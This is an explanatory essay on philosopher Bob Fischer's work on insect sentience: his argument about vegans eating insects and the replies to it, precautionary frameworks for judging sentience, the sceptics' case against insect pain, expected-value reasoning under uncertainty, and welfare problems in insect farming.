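# Bob Fischer on insect sentience and insect welfare

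## How did Bob Fischer come to work on insects?

Bob Fischer is a philosopher at Texas State University who works on animal ethics. Over the past decade, a growing share of his work has dealt with whether insects can feel anything, how anyone could find out, and what people who farm, study or poison them should do in the meantime. He is also a researcher at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that compares different ways of doing good. The author's note to his *The Case for Insect Consciousness* (2025) also lists him as a board member of the Insect Welfare Research Society and the Arthropoda Foundation, which are both concerned with the welfare of insects and their relatives.

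Fischer did much of this work with others, most often the entomologist Meghan Barrett. His Texas State University staff page, *Dr. Bob Fischer*, lists fifteen papers and columns that the two coauthored, sometimes with others, between 2023 and 2025, on subjects from the slaughter of fly larvae to the conservation of lice. One of them responds to a well-known 1984 case against insect pain by Eisemann and colleagues, who argued, among other things, that insect brains are too simple and have too few neurons. In a summary on Rethink Priorities' site, Barrett and Fischer reply that there is some evidence from vertebrates that different brain structures can produce pain.

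Fischer's views on insects have changed. In an early paper, he argued that vegans ought to eat them.

### Sentience, valence and nociception

Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In an interview for Our Hen House's animal rights podcast (*Transcript for Episode 701, Interview with Bob Fischer*), Fischer gives pleasure, pain, sadness, frustration and joy as examples. Philosophers call this good or bad quality "valence" and describe experiences that have it as "valenced".

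Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli by the nervous system, and it can occur without felt pain. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand back before it hurts, because a signal through the spinal cord triggers the muscles before a slower signal reaches the brain. Researchers generally agree that insects have nociception, but they dispute whether insects feel anything when it occurs.

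We can mostly settle this for people by asking them, but insects can't report their feelings, so researchers have to rely on behaviour, physiology and evolutionary history. Fischer points out in the interview that all of this evidence becomes harder to interpret the further an animal is from humans. Insects have very different brains from ours, and their bodies mislead our intuitions.

Entomologists have trained bees to associate one colour with a reward and another with something unpleasant, and then shown them a colour in between. Bees were more likely to approach it if they had just received a reward, and warier if they had just had a bad experience. Fischer thinks such tests clearly show that bees and fruit flies have valenced states, meaning that their brains mark things as good or bad. But he allows that these states might be unconscious, so a bee could behave pessimistically without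 feeling anything.

### The argument for eating insects

*Bugging the Strict Vegan* (Fischer, 2016) challenges vegans who refuse to eat insects. As Fischer reconstructs their reasoning, the evidence for insect sentience is unclear but suggestive for some species, such as honey bees. They also reason that people are biased judges, since people tend to deny minds to the animals they eat. If insects are conscious, killing them for food does a great deal of unnecessary harm, so these vegans conclude that it is better to leave insects alone.

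Fischer thinks the usual replies won't persuade a vegan. A critic can say that insects are very unlikely to be sentient, but a vegan who wants to do the least harm will answer that even a tiny chance matters when there is a harmless alternative. The critic can also say that a painless death is no loss to a cricket, because it has no plans for the future, but few vegans would accept the same argument about chickens.

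Fischer replies that there is no harmless alternative. Ploughs and combine harvesters kill mice, voles, rabbits, songbirds and toads. In 2003, Steven Davis used this fact to argue that people should eat some pasture-raised beef. Fischer thinks Davis's argument fails, because critics showed that he underestimated the harm of raising cattle and made a good case that he overestimated deaths in the fields. But no one in that dispute denied that crop farming kills some animals. A vegan who replaces part of a plant diet with insects therefore trades harm to animals known to be sentient for harm to animals that may not be. Fischer recommends this trade, though he grants that the insects killed would probably far outnumber the field mice saved.

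He supports this with a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill a person on the track and a bystander can divert it into a canyon. If the trolley looks empty, the bystander should divert it, even though someone might be inside. The vegan may object that insects do not look "empty" and that whether they are sentient is simply an open question. Fischer then supposes that the bystander cannot tell whether anyone is on board, and he admits that intuitions about this case will differ. In a third version, the trolley has no roof and the bystander can see that the seats are unoccupied, though someone could be hiding under them. Fischer thinks it would be wrong to let the person on the track die because of that possibility. He argues that the standard of evidence should depend on how much caution would harm others. This seems right as far as it goes, but in the roofless case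 the bystander has looked inside and seen nobody, and the vegan more or less disputes that we have done the same with insects.

Fischer considers whether a better precautionary principle could justify the vegan's refusal to eat insects. A rule to treat everything that might be sentient as sentient would cover tables and chairs, since panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious, might be true. A cut-off at a 50% probability of sentience would treat a creature at 49% the same as one at 1%. Fischer instead sorts creatures into rough bands of definitely, probably and perhaps conscious. A creature gets the benefit of the doubt only if this does not prevent people from meeting their obligations to creatures in a higher band. Field mice belong in one of the upper bands and mealworms at best in the lowest, so by this rule the vegan should eat the mealworms.

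Fischer lets the vegan suppose that growing soybeans kills 1,000 clearly sentient animals per acre. An acre yields about 2,868 pounds of beans, and matching that weight would take about 13 million mealworms at 100 milligrams each. If there is only a 1% chance that mealworms are sentient, eating them counts as the equivalent of 130,090 deaths, against 1,000 for the soybeans, which seems to strongly favor the vegan. But Fischer observes that this leaves out pesticides. He takes a conservative figure of 100 million insects per acre and supposes that pesticides affect a fifth of them. At the same 1%, those 20 million insects add 200,000 to the soybean total, bringing it to 201,000, so eating insects does less harm by this count.

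The 1% makes little difference because it applies to insects on both sides of the comparison. The result depends almost entirely on how many insects the pesticides kill. If Fischer's other numbers are kept, the break-even point is reached when pesticides kill about 13% of the insects in the field, not far below the 20% he assumed.

An obvious problem is that farmed insects have to eat. If farmers grow crops for them, the field mice killed in the process have to be counted again. Fischer answered, in a single paragraph near the end, that insects can live mainly on food waste.

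### Tomasik's reply

Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering on the website Reducing Suffering, thought that this paragraph should have been far more prominent. He argued that most commercial farms in rich countries that raise insects for people feed them grain, fruit and vegetables, so eating insects usually means growing more crops than eating plants directly. Fischer's argument assumes that insects replace crop farming. If Tomasik is right, it supports the opposite conclusion, that a vegan who worries about field mice should avoid farmed insects. Fischer largely conceded the point in a reply in February 2017. He had been thinking of a woman in Denver who raised crickets on spent grain from a local brewery, and he said the argument might still work, but only if that grain would otherwise go to waste.

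Tomasik also went after the 1,000 field deaths per acre. That is 2,471 per hectare, whereas Davis, whose figure critics already thought too high, had estimated 15. Fischer answered that he never believed the number and had offered it only for the sake of argument. It was never going to matter much. The precautionary version needs only that some field animals die, and in the arithmetic the pesticides swamp them. (He later returned to the subject with one of Davis's critics, in a 2018 paper called *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture*.)

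The objection about size weakens the calculation more, because the calculation assumes that every invertebrate death counts equally. The figure of 100 million per acre originally comes from a survey of forest soil in which the great majority of the animals were mites and springtails. A mealworm is at least ten times as long as most of these, so it has very roughly a thousand times the volume. Tomasik supposed that each mite, springtail and thrips matters half as much as a mealworm. The pesticide deaths then come to about 13 million mealworm-equivalents, compared with the 13 million mealworms needed to replace the soybeans. He argued that Fischer should have called the result unclear, but did not claim that this settled the matter in favour of plants.

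Fischer was surprised that anyone would discount springtails further when he had already set the odds of sentience so low. But Tomasik's point is about the ratio between a mite and a mealworm, so it holds whether those odds are 1% or 100%. Fischer granted that there was plenty of room to disagree about the numbers, and took this as a reason to use expected-utility arguments only as rough heuristics.

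Fischer's *Bugging the Strict Vegan* cites the philosopher C. D. Meyers for the claim that most insects like crowded, hot and filthy conditions, and so would not suffer on farms. Tomasik replied with reports of disease, cannibalism and mass die-offs, including one company that lost half its crickets within 8 to 12 hours, and of larvae cooked alive. Fischer thought that insects probably die faster than mammals or birds do, but he agreed that the calculation needed this material and wrote that he was sorry to have left it out. How farmed insects live and die later became one of his main subjects.

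### If insects are conscious after all

After Tomasik, the argument holds at best for insects raised on real waste, and only in its precautionary version, which works only if insects stay in the "perhaps" band. In the same year, the philosopher Colin Klein and the neuroscientist Andrew Barron, both at Macquarie University, gave a reason to move them out of it by claiming that insects have the capacity for subjective experience. In humans, they think, this capacity depends on structures in and around the midbrain, which combine information about the senses, the body's needs and its movements into a single model. They argued that the insect brain does the same type of processing, so it should support the same basic capacity. In *Insect consciousness*, a response to the first 19 commentaries, Klein and Barron (2016) added that if insects are conscious at all, it is obvious that they feel pain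 in the most basic sense, much as they feel hunger.

Fischer wrote one of those commentaries, and asked what would follow for ethics if Klein and Barron were right. He argued that insects might well be able to feel pain, and that the standard approach to animal ethics would then have implausible results, so philosophers would need an alternative. On the standard approach, sentience determines which things might deserve moral consideration. If insects are sentient, people have obligations *to* them, not merely *regarding* them, as one might have regarding a neighbour's beehive. And people now kill enormous numbers of insects, mostly without meaning to. Klein and Barron report that Fischer suggested distinguishing between basic and sophisticated interests, which might help rank the claims of different animals. They were sympathetic, but thought that any ranking has to wait for better evidence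 about what insects are conscious of.

This commentary is in some tension with *Bugging the Strict Vegan*. If mealworms belong in the same band as field mice, the priority rule no longer favours the mice, which leaves only counting, the weakest part of Fischer's case.

Three years later, Fischer was still defending entomophagy, the eating of insects by people, this time to entomologists. *How to Reply to Some Ethical Objections to Entomophagy* (Fischer 2019), published in the *Annals of the Entomological Society of America*, offers possible replies to three moral objections. One is the precautionary objection, which he shortens to "Don't know, don't farm." In 2016 he had answered it by denying that plant farming is the safe option. Another objection is that insect farms kill so many animals that even a minute chance of consciousness makes plants the better choice. He had earlier answered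 this by pointing to the number of insects that pesticides kill.

The remaining objection is that farmed insects may have "net negative lives", with more pain than pleasure, in which case it would be wrong to breed them. Considerations about food waste and field mice don't answer this objection, because it depends on what the insects' lives are like, the question Fischer regretted neglecting in 2016. He closes the article by asking whether animal advocates and promoters of insect eating could form alliances even if they never resolve the moral dispute.

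### The change of mind

The magazine *Asterisk* first published *The Case for Insect Consciousness* in January 2025. In it Fischer says he had been undecided for years, sometimes defending the idea of insect pain and more often arguing against it. He counts the 2019 entomophagy article as an argument against it. As a defense, he cites a paper he wrote with Brendon Larson the same year, which urged ethical caution about collecting insects for conservation.

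Two collaborations led Fischer to work on insects. In 2021 he began working with colleagues on how to compare the intensity of pain across species, and they were surprised to find that insects did not differ much from many other animals in either the probability of pain or its relative intensity. Around the same time he started working with an entomologist trained in neuroscience, whom he doesn't name, and she showed him how weak some of the arguments against insect pain were. For example, sceptics like to mention male praying mantises that go on mating while the female eats them, but tend not to mention how fiercely males often fight to avoid being eaten. As he read more, he became less confident in any theory that would rule insects out.

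The essay's main evidence is a 2023 experiment by Jang and colleagues in Korea. Fruit flies normally lack the receptor that makes chilli burn, so the team bred flies with the human version in their nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli. When the researchers brushed larvae with capsaicin, the chemical in hot peppers, ordinary larvae didn't react, but the modified ones curled, rolled and thrashed. Hungry adult flies with the receptor sipped food laced with capsaicin, ran off and rubbed their mouthparts, and eventually starved rather than eat it. Drugs that relieve pain or distress in humans, including ibuprofen and gabapentin, changed the flies' responses.

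Fischer argues that either fruit flies are poor models of human pain, in which case many researchers are wasting their time, or they are good ones, which is a reason to think that flies feel pain and don't just have nociception. This seems too quick. A fly could be useful for screening painkillers because its nociceptive wiring resembles ours, whether or not it feels anything, and Fischer notes that a model need not share every feature of its target.

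A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was also posted, made a related point with numbers. If an insect in pain always reacts vigorously to injury, and one that feels nothing still does so half the time because evolution favours animals that avoid damage, then seeing the reaction only doubles the odds that the insect is in pain. That is some evidence, but someone who started with low odds will still have fairly low ones. Fischer relies more on the accumulation of such evidence, and on the lack of any agreed theory of consciousness that would explain it away.

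Fischer worries, "quite sincerely", that he has been too willing to give insects the benefit of the doubt. His feelings mostly pull the other way, though. In the Our Hen House interview, he says he can weep over chickens and even feel for carp, before his sympathy gives out somewhere around insects. He distrusts that reaction too, because other people say the same about chickens. In the essay, he suggests that if ants were as large and as rare as rhinos, he would find it very hard to deny that they are sentient, even if their brains were no bigger than they are now. In 2016 he had the strict vegan he was arguing against make much the same point, that our sympathies follow irrelevant features.

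Fischer's requests are fairly modest. He thinks people who already care about how we treat animals should extend some of that concern to insects and fund research into what insects need. He does not oppose pesticides or the use of fruit flies in pain research.

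## When is the evidence for insect sentience strong enough to act on?

Researchers probably won't settle soon whether insects feel anything, and people keep farming them, spraying them and using them in experiments. So Fischer has also worked on the more tractable question of how much evidence should be enough to justify some protection. A precautionary framework is a rule that answers this question, and its designers must trade off two errors. A false positive means treating an animal as sentient when it is not, which wastes money and effort. A false negative means treating a sentient animal as if it felt nothing, which could mean an enormous amount of suffering because insects are so numerous.

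### The five-of-eight threshold

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, at first thought very little evidence should be required. In *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017), he proposed that one credible sign of sentience in one species should be enough to bring its whole order (a large grouping, such as the flies or the beetles) under animal protection law. He still wanted to require some evidence, partly because presuming that every animal is sentient would cover fruit flies and nematode worms and hinder biomedical research.

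The framework that Fischer defends is more demanding. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on over 300 studies to advise on how UK law should treat octopuses, crabs and their relatives. They used eight criteria, four about the nervous system and four about behaviour. Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, then applied the same criteria to six orders of insects. Two orders did best:

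| Criterion | Adult flies and mosquitoes | Adult cockroaches and termites |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Met | Met |
| Brain regions that integrate information from several senses | Met | Met |
| Pathways linking the nociceptors to those regions | Met | Met |
| Responses to harm that change with painkillers or similar chemicals | Met | Met |
| Trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward | Met | Not established |
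| Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | Not established | Met |
| Learning to associate harm with a neutral cue | Met | Met |
| Seeking out painkillers when injured | Not established | Not established |

A criterion counts as met only if the reviewers have high or very high confidence in it. Meeting three criteria counts as "substantial" evidence of sentience, five as "strong" evidence and seven as "very strong" evidence. Octopuses met seven criteria and true crabs met five. But Birch and his coauthors did not apply their own thresholds strictly. They recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, including a family of shrimps for which they had high confidence in only one criterion, reasoning that the law already covers every vertebrate based on evidence from a few well-studied species, such as laboratory rats.

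Adults of most other insect orders met three or four criteria, as did young flies and cockroaches. Adult beetles met fewer, which matters for mealworms because they are beetle larvae. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect fails a criterion, but they found large gaps in the research, especially on juveniles.

### What "strong evidence" does not mean

In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) use "strong evidence of sentience" to mean evidence good enough to justify precautions. They warn against reading it as "probably sentient". On their account, an animal that passes the threshold need not be sentient, and the probability that it is need not even be above 50%.

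They have to say this because bodies that feel nothing can meet many of the criteria. Unconscious humans have nociceptors, integrative brain regions and the pathways between them, and their responses to harm change with painkillers. Decerebrate rats, in which a surgeon has cut off the higher brain, still protect their injuries flexibly, and decerebrate cats can learn simple associations. Together, these examples cover all six criteria that cockroaches meet. Flies do slightly better because they meet the trade-offs criterion, which none of these examples meets.

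Some unconscious bodies meet some of the six criteria, but this weakens the evidence less than it seems to. None of them meets all six, and someone under anaesthetic has the relevant anatomy because they can feel things when awake. Fischer and his coauthors answer that a rule excluding every trait found in unconscious bodies would suit someone looking for conclusive proof, but would produce too many false negatives while research is still young.

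### The argument from birds

Fischer and three colleagues set out to defend the threshold of five criteria, which they thought nobody had yet defended properly. One of them, Alexandra Schnell, had helped write the original framework. Their defence is historical. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act from a handful of species to warm-blooded animals generally, including birds. By then researchers had identified integrative regions in bird brains, shown that painkillers affected birds' responses, and trained birds, mostly pigeons, to avoid punishment. The evidence on nociceptors was mixed, and nobody had tested whether birds make trade-offs, tend their wounds or seek out painkillers. Fischer and colleagues judge that this evidence met three criteria with high confidence and two more with less.

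The argument then runs:

1. The US gave birds legal protection on evidence that met about three of the eight criteria.
2. It was right to do so.
3. Some adult insects now meet six.
4. If weaker evidence justified legal protection, then better evidence justifies at least moral consideration, which is a lighter demand because no court enforces it.

So people should take some precautions with some insects. If all insects are assessed together, as all birds were, the total rises to seven, but only because evidence of trade-offs in flies and wound-tending in cockroaches is then counted for both groups.

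An obvious objection is that birds were always much more likely to be sentient than insects, so we approve of the 1970 decision because of that prior probability, and the published studies matter little. The authors reply that the prior was lower then than it seems now. Behaviourism was still influential in psychology, and many people thought that consciousness required language or a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, and birds have neither. This is a fair point about 1970, but we approve of the decision knowing how well the evidence for birds later turned out. A decision can turn out right even if there wasn't enough evidence for it at the time. People in 1970 also had evidence from living with parrots and hens, which checklists don't record.

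A bigger problem is that the law, for political reasons, did not cover birds used in research or agriculture, where protection would have cost the most. Fischer and his coauthors agree that costlier precautions require stronger evidence. The precedent therefore supports protecting animals on modest evidence when this is cheap, and it is weakest for insects on farms and in laboratories. Their conclusion probably still holds, because they argue only that insects deserve moral consideration. They add that this need not be a heavy burden, since chickens have some basic legal protection and farmers still keep them in extraordinary numbers at very high densities. This is reassuring for industry, but it also suggests that protection might do little to help insects.

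### Fewer false positives

Fischer and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce false positives without adding many false negatives. At present, an animal scores zero on a criterion whether researchers looked for the trait and found it missing or never looked. They want evidence that a trait is absent to count against sentience. For now this would change very little, because they know of only one relevant insect study, on whether Hymenoptera (the order that includes bees, wasps and ants) seek out painkillers.

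They also consider weighting the criteria. Seeking painkillers might be worth two points and associative learning one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the points. The exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but they let people check whether a disagreement matters. If painkiller-seeking counts double and everything else counts once, flies with full marks on their six criteria have six points out of nine, which is still a slightly higher share than five out of eight.

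There are good reasons not to give the criteria equal weight. An animal with pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions must have both nociceptors and integrative brain regions, so treating the first three criteria as separate evidence partly counts the same fact three times. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, think that basic associative learning falls well short of showing consciousness. Trade-offs have done much to change opinions about crabs and insects, but critics have questioned the link between the behaviour and the experience, as Brown and Birch (2025) acknowledge in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*

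The last refinement would make more use of evolutionary history. Reviewers currently judge an entire order from a few species. Most of the data on bees, wasps and ants comes from fairly large social species, but most species in that order are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps, so this could produce false positives. Fleas and scorpionflies, on the other hand, would get a very low rating for nociceptors only because nobody has studied them. They are the closest relatives of the flies, and every insect studied so far has genes for at least some of the ion channels that detect harm, so they very likely have them too.

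The authors do not produce a revised scorecard. They expect that a better one could change which precautions people should take, including whether the law should treat certain insects as sentient, but not whether people should take precautions at all.

### Pain research since 1984

Barrett and Fischer's 2025 review, *The Era Beyond Eisemann et al. (1984)*, discusses the older paper that people still cite as evidence that insects feel no pain. Rowe's *Research Summary* covers the older paper's six claims and the replies to them. Several of the claims are now outdated. In 1984 nobody had found nociceptors in insects, but researchers have since found them in several species. Eisemann and colleagues wrote that insects do not protect injured body parts, but a bumblebee will groom an antenna that a hot probe has touched, and injured crickets have refused food and mates while they groomed the wound.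 The largest insect brain measured so far, a tarantula hawk wasp's, has about 1.8 million neurons, as many as a small gecko's.

Older experiments suggested that insects make their own opioid painkillers, as mammals do. Genetic evidence now indicates that the opioid system evolved only in vertebrates, so those results need another explanation. Barrett and Fischer think that other chemicals could play a similar role, and that the best candidate is GABA, a common chemical messenger in the nervous system.

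The 1984 paper also relied on reports of insects behaving normally after severe injuries, such as ants walking on a crushed leg. Barrett and Fischer object that these are anecdotes. When researchers counted, only 0.63% of badly injured black soldier fly larvae tried to eat their own wounds. Injury can also have lasting effects that a casual observer would miss. Fischer mentions that fruit flies normally try to escape at 42°C, but at 38°C after losing a leg.

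Barrett and Fischer conclude from this only that it is an open question whether insects feel pain. They also point out that Eisemann and colleagues, who were sceptical, recommended treating insects with caution, which people who cite the sceptics tend to forget.

### The case against insect pain

The best sceptics no longer deny that insects have nociceptors or can learn. Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, accepts both and bases her argument on how insect brains process information. In one set of experiments, patients with electrodes in their brains moved a muscle as soon as they felt pain from a laser pulse. Brain regions that process harmful stimuli became active more than 120 milliseconds before the earliest movement, which suggests that this activity came before any conscious pain. Adamo concludes that people feel pain only when a wider network combines this activity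 with emotion, memory and thought. Insects seem to lack such a network. Their mushroom bodies and central complex both process harmful stimuli but have no direct connection to each other. A honey bee's mushroom bodies can contain 170,000 neurons, but only a few hundred carry signals out.

Adamo also argues that insects would not have evolved pain if they could manage without it. Even 100 extra neurons would add 0.1% to the resources a fruit fly's brain needs, and machines can already produce similar behaviour, presumably without feeling anything. Characters in a video game limp and guard their wounds, and one robot accepted only high-quality "food" when there were signs of an artificial predator. This argument is less convincing. It assumes that feeling requires additional circuits, when it might come with the ones an animal needs anyway. One of Adamo's own examples is a robotic rat that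 solves a water maze as a real rat does, but that gives us little reason to think that real rats feel nothing.

Still, the robots and cockroaches both show how little can follow from behaviour alone. Many animals stop trying to escape after repeated inescapable shocks, and researchers have used this response in mammals as a model of depression. Adamo points out that a cockroach leg attached to a cluster of about 1,000 neurons can show something similar. Chittka and colleagues accept that the behaviour is not necessarily a sign of sentience. But they note that antidepressants relieve the condition in some intact insects, and think the drugs would be unlikely to work in an animal with a disconnected brain. They think the probability that insects have some form of experience is growing, but they are not certain.

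Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, go further than Adamo. On their theory, a brain can feel a stimulus only if it is aware of its own processing, which requires layers of circuits that predict the results of that processing. They find no such wiring in the fruit fly and conclude that flies cannot feel pain. They also argue against Klein and Barron's premise that the midbrain is enough for experience. Removing the visual part of the midbrain has only modest effects on visual awareness in rodents and primates, while damage to the visual cortex leaves people blind.

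If their theory is right, most of the eight criteria are irrelevant. But researchers do not agree on any theory of consciousness. Key and colleagues call their premises contestable and say they have not proved their conclusion categorically. Adamo also concedes that all other brains will fail a test modelled on human brains, and that insects might have a more modest kind of pain. Someone could accept nearly everything these sceptics say and still put the chance of insect pain at a few percent. Adamo reports taking precautions with the insects in her laboratory.

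### Small chances and large numbers

People can use a threshold to decide whether to do something for insects, but not how much to do or what to give up for it. To decide those, they usually calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose a donor can spare either a million people or a billion insects an hour of pain. The donor thinks there is a 1% chance that insects can feel, in which case the hour would be as bad for each insect as for each person. Helping the insects would then prevent 10 million expected hours of pain, while helping the people would prevent 1 million. Even if an insect's pain were only a fifth as bad as a person's, helping the insects would prevent twice as much expected suffering. The philosopher Jeff Sebo calls this kind of result the "rebugnant conclusion".

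Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, looked for a way to resist it in 2023. She finds it arbitrary to simply count human suffering for more, since nothing seems to determine whether humans should count for twice as much or a hundred times as much. She turned instead to attitudes to risk, and distinguished three kinds of risk aversion, which do not all favour the same animals. Clatterbuck and Fischer then published *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* in the journal *Ethics* in 2024.

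Some people most want to avoid the worst outcome, in this case that insects can feel and a billion of them suffer. To model this attitude, Clatterbuck uses a formula from the philosopher Lara Buchak that squares the probability of doing better than the worst case. In the example above, this lowers the 99% chance that insects feel nothing to about 98%. The donor then acts as if the chance of sentience were almost 2%, and the insects' side of the comparison doubles to nearly 20 million hours.

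Other donors most want to avoid achieving nothing. A donor who helps the insects has, by their own estimate, a 99% chance of wasting the money. If a donor who wants to avoid this squares the probability of making a difference, 1% becomes 0.01%. Helping the insects then counts for only 100,000 hours, a tenth as much as helping the people.

These two attitudes can both seem cautious, so advice to "err on the side of caution" does not settle much by itself. The five-of-eight threshold reflects fear of the worst case, since using it risks wasted effort to avoid overlooking suffering. With these numbers, the chance of sentience only has to rise above about 3% for a donor who fears futility to favor the insects again. In Clatterbuck's own example, which compares 100 million shrimp with 1,000 people, the switch comes at 20%, and Rethink Priorities' average estimate of the chance that shrimp are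 sentient was about 43%.

It is also unclear whether fear of futility is reasonable. Hilary Greaves and colleagues have objected that it is a concern about oneself, because what matters is how well the world goes and not whether one's own donation improved it. Clatterbuck replies that an impartial observer might care how many of the possible futures get better, as well as by how much. A donor who fears futility could spread money over five kinds of invertebrate, each with a 10% chance of sentience. Clatterbuck puts the chance of helping at least one sentient kind at 50%, but if the five chances are independent it is about 41%. If sentience is so hard to evolve that either all five kinds have it or none do, spreading the money leaves the chance at 10%.

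The third attitude is a dislike of acting on unknown odds. Someone who has watched a coin land a thousand times and someone who has never seen it before may both put heads at 50%, but the second person might reasonably refuse to bet. Estimates for insects are much like the second person's. This attitude favours spending on humans, or on research into whether insects are sentient, though Clatterbuck does not model it formally. In her comparison, spending on chickens beats spending on shrimp or humans on expected value and under the other two kinds of risk aversion, because chickens are numerous and very probably sentient.

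### The 2026 open letter

Governments rarely use a formula to make these choices. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends tests for whether a precaution is proportionate. But before anyone can apply such tests to insects, someone has to decide that the evidence warrants review. In the UK, the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient and lets ministers add other animals, but no standing process determines when they should consider doing so.

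On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals asked ministers at the UK's environment department to create one. Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, reproduces their open letter, which singles out insects, including those farmed for food and feed. They quote a 2024 declaration, signed by nearly 600 academics, that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of sentience in insects. The signatories also want recognition to have more practical effect. Crabs and octopuses still fall outside the Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against mistreating animals, five years after Birch and his coauthors recommended including them. The signatories do not ask ministers to recognise insects now, and they do not specify how much evidence should trigger a review.

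## What does Fischer think should change in insect farming?

Fischer wants insect farmers to plan for welfare now, while companies are still designing many of their largest farms. He has not called for the industry to stop. Most of his work on the industry deals with practical questions, such as how crowded larvae should be and how to kill them quickly.

### The size of the industry

Nobody has a good recent count of farmed insects. Browning and Veit put the number slaughtered at around 1 trillion a year, compared with around 70 billion chickens, 1.5 billion pigs and 300 million cattle. Most figures like this go back to a 2020 estimate by Abraham Rowe. In a 2024 interview on the animal advocacy podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp, Fischer pointed out that Rowe counted only insects raised for food and feed, which leaves out silkworms and insects farmed for dyes and shellac.

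The main farmed species are black soldier flies, yellow mealworms and crickets, and their biggest market is feed for farmed fish and shrimp. Farmers raise some 200 to 300 billion black soldier flies a year and kill most of them as larvae, as they do with mealworms. The case for precaution is somewhat weaker for larvae than for adults, since fly larvae are known to meet fewer of the eight criteria for sentience, but only because nobody has yet tested them on the rest.

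In *Challenges in farmed insect welfare*, Barrett and Fischer (2023) cited forecasts of more than 8 trillion farmed insects a year by 2030. They expected a single "world-scale" plant to eventually rear at least 15 trillion. These forecasts now look optimistic. In *The Case Against Insect Farming*, the Center for Biological Diversity argues that the industry has not delivered what it promised. At a workshop in Poland, insect breeders, sellers, scientists and lawyers complained of high energy and labour costs and listed falling demand and Asian competition among the threats.

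### What the law requires

*Identification of Legal Barriers to the Rearing and Processing of Insects* (Zięty, Zębek and colleagues, 2026) describes that workshop and the EU rules that apply to insect farms. EU feed-safety law treats farmed insects as farm animals, so farmers can't feed them manure or catering waste. But Directive 98/58/EC, which sets general welfare standards for farm animals, excludes invertebrates.

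The EU has no rules on insect slaughter either. Animal protein for fish feed once had to come from abattoirs with detailed slaughter protocols. Insect farms could not meet this condition, so the EU dropped it for them and has not replaced it. Member states can go further, and the Netherlands requires farmers to keep insects free from hunger, pain and fear, among other things. The industry's European trade body has published a welfare information sheet, but it isn't binding.

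The feed rules also limit Fischer's early argument for eating insects. After Tomasik's criticism, the argument worked only for insects raised on real waste, and farmers in the EU can't legally use much of that waste, though they may use some by-products of food production.

### Why proof of sentience would not be enough

Barrett and Fischer think the literature has spent too much effort on whether insect welfare matters and too little on how to improve it. Even if researchers proved that black soldier fly larvae feel pain, farmers would still not know what hurts them, or whether a given bin was too hot or too crowded.

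Methods for managing the welfare of other livestock don't transfer easily to insects. Pig farmers can judge welfare partly by how many animals die before slaughter, but a dead insect may disappear, because it has no bones and the others can eat all of it. A change of a few degrees hardly matters to a pig, which regulates its own temperature, but it quickly changes an insect's body temperature. Most entomologists start from the Five Freedoms, a set of standards devised for vertebrate livestock in 1965. One of these is freedom from fear, which nobody knows how to assess in mealworms.

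Results from one group of insects may not apply to another. People eat more than 2,000 species, though only seven are farmed in very large numbers. Insects breed so fast that populations of one species on different farms can soon diverge genetically. Flies and beetles also rebuild most of their bodies during metamorphosis, including parts of the nervous system, so larvae and adults may have quite different needs. Researchers usually study a few grams of insects at a time, while farmers raise tons of them in dense containers that can overheat in ways a small experiment would not reveal.

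Breeding could make existing advice obsolete. Selection has raised the growth rate of broiler chickens by over 300% and given many of them painful skeletal disorders. In 2019 Zhan and colleagues genetically modified black soldier flies to produce larvae almost four times the usual weight. Barrett and Fischer note that nobody knows how this affects the larvae's welfare.

They recommend that ethicists, entomologists and producers work together, check laboratory findings on real farms, and keep revising their welfare assessments as the animals and machines change. This advice is sensible, though rather general. Small mistakes matter at the scale they expect, because conditions that suited all but one insect in a million would still be unsuitable for 15 million insects a year at a world-scale plant.

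### Black soldier flies and mealworms

In *Welfare considerations for farming black soldier flies* (2023), Barrett, Chia and colleagues, including Fischer, tried to work out what this means for one species. They adopt a strong precautionary rule that people should treat insects as sentient because they may be. In 2016 Fischer had rejected a very similar rule because it would also cover tables and chairs. The review defends its rule on the more practical ground that farmers who consider welfare now may avoid expensive refitting later if regulators or the public demand changes.

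The authors use death rates as a rough proxy for welfare, though they concede that the measure is very coarse, and the problem of vanishing bodies makes it coarser still. On one Indonesian farm, 70% of eggs hatched, 70% of larvae survived to pupate and 80% of pupae became adults. The authors think this leaves significant room for improvement. But a female lays 600 to 700 eggs, and only about two of them would survive to breed in a stable wild population, so survival is far higher on the farm than in the wild. The farm's larvae could still live badly, which suggests that we can learn fairly little from death rates about what life is like for the survivors.

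They also look at conditions that may harm the flies without killing them:

- **Feed.** Larvae eat things like vegetable by-products and spent brewers' grain, but farms typically give adults only water. Farmed adults live 8 to 14 days, while adults with enough food and water can live for up to 73. Farmers may also withhold food from larvae for 24 to 48 hours before slaughter to empty their guts.
- **Density.** A common arrangement puts about 40,000 larvae in a square metre, or four per square centimetre.
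- **Light.** Larvae avoid light and bury themselves. Adults need it to mate, and some farms keep them in the dark for several days until they want eggs.
- **Disease.** The species has a strong immune system suited to living in manure and rotting food. Some farms still raise the youngest larvae in separate nurseries to protect older ones from infection.

Barrett and colleagues include these conditions because similar ones harm farmed vertebrates. That is a reason to investigate, but the comparison can mislead. Four larvae per square centimetre might be fine for an animal that burrows into rotting fruit, even though it sounds awful to us. In the podcast interview, Fischer said researchers still have to answer basic questions, including what densities and humidity are tolerable.

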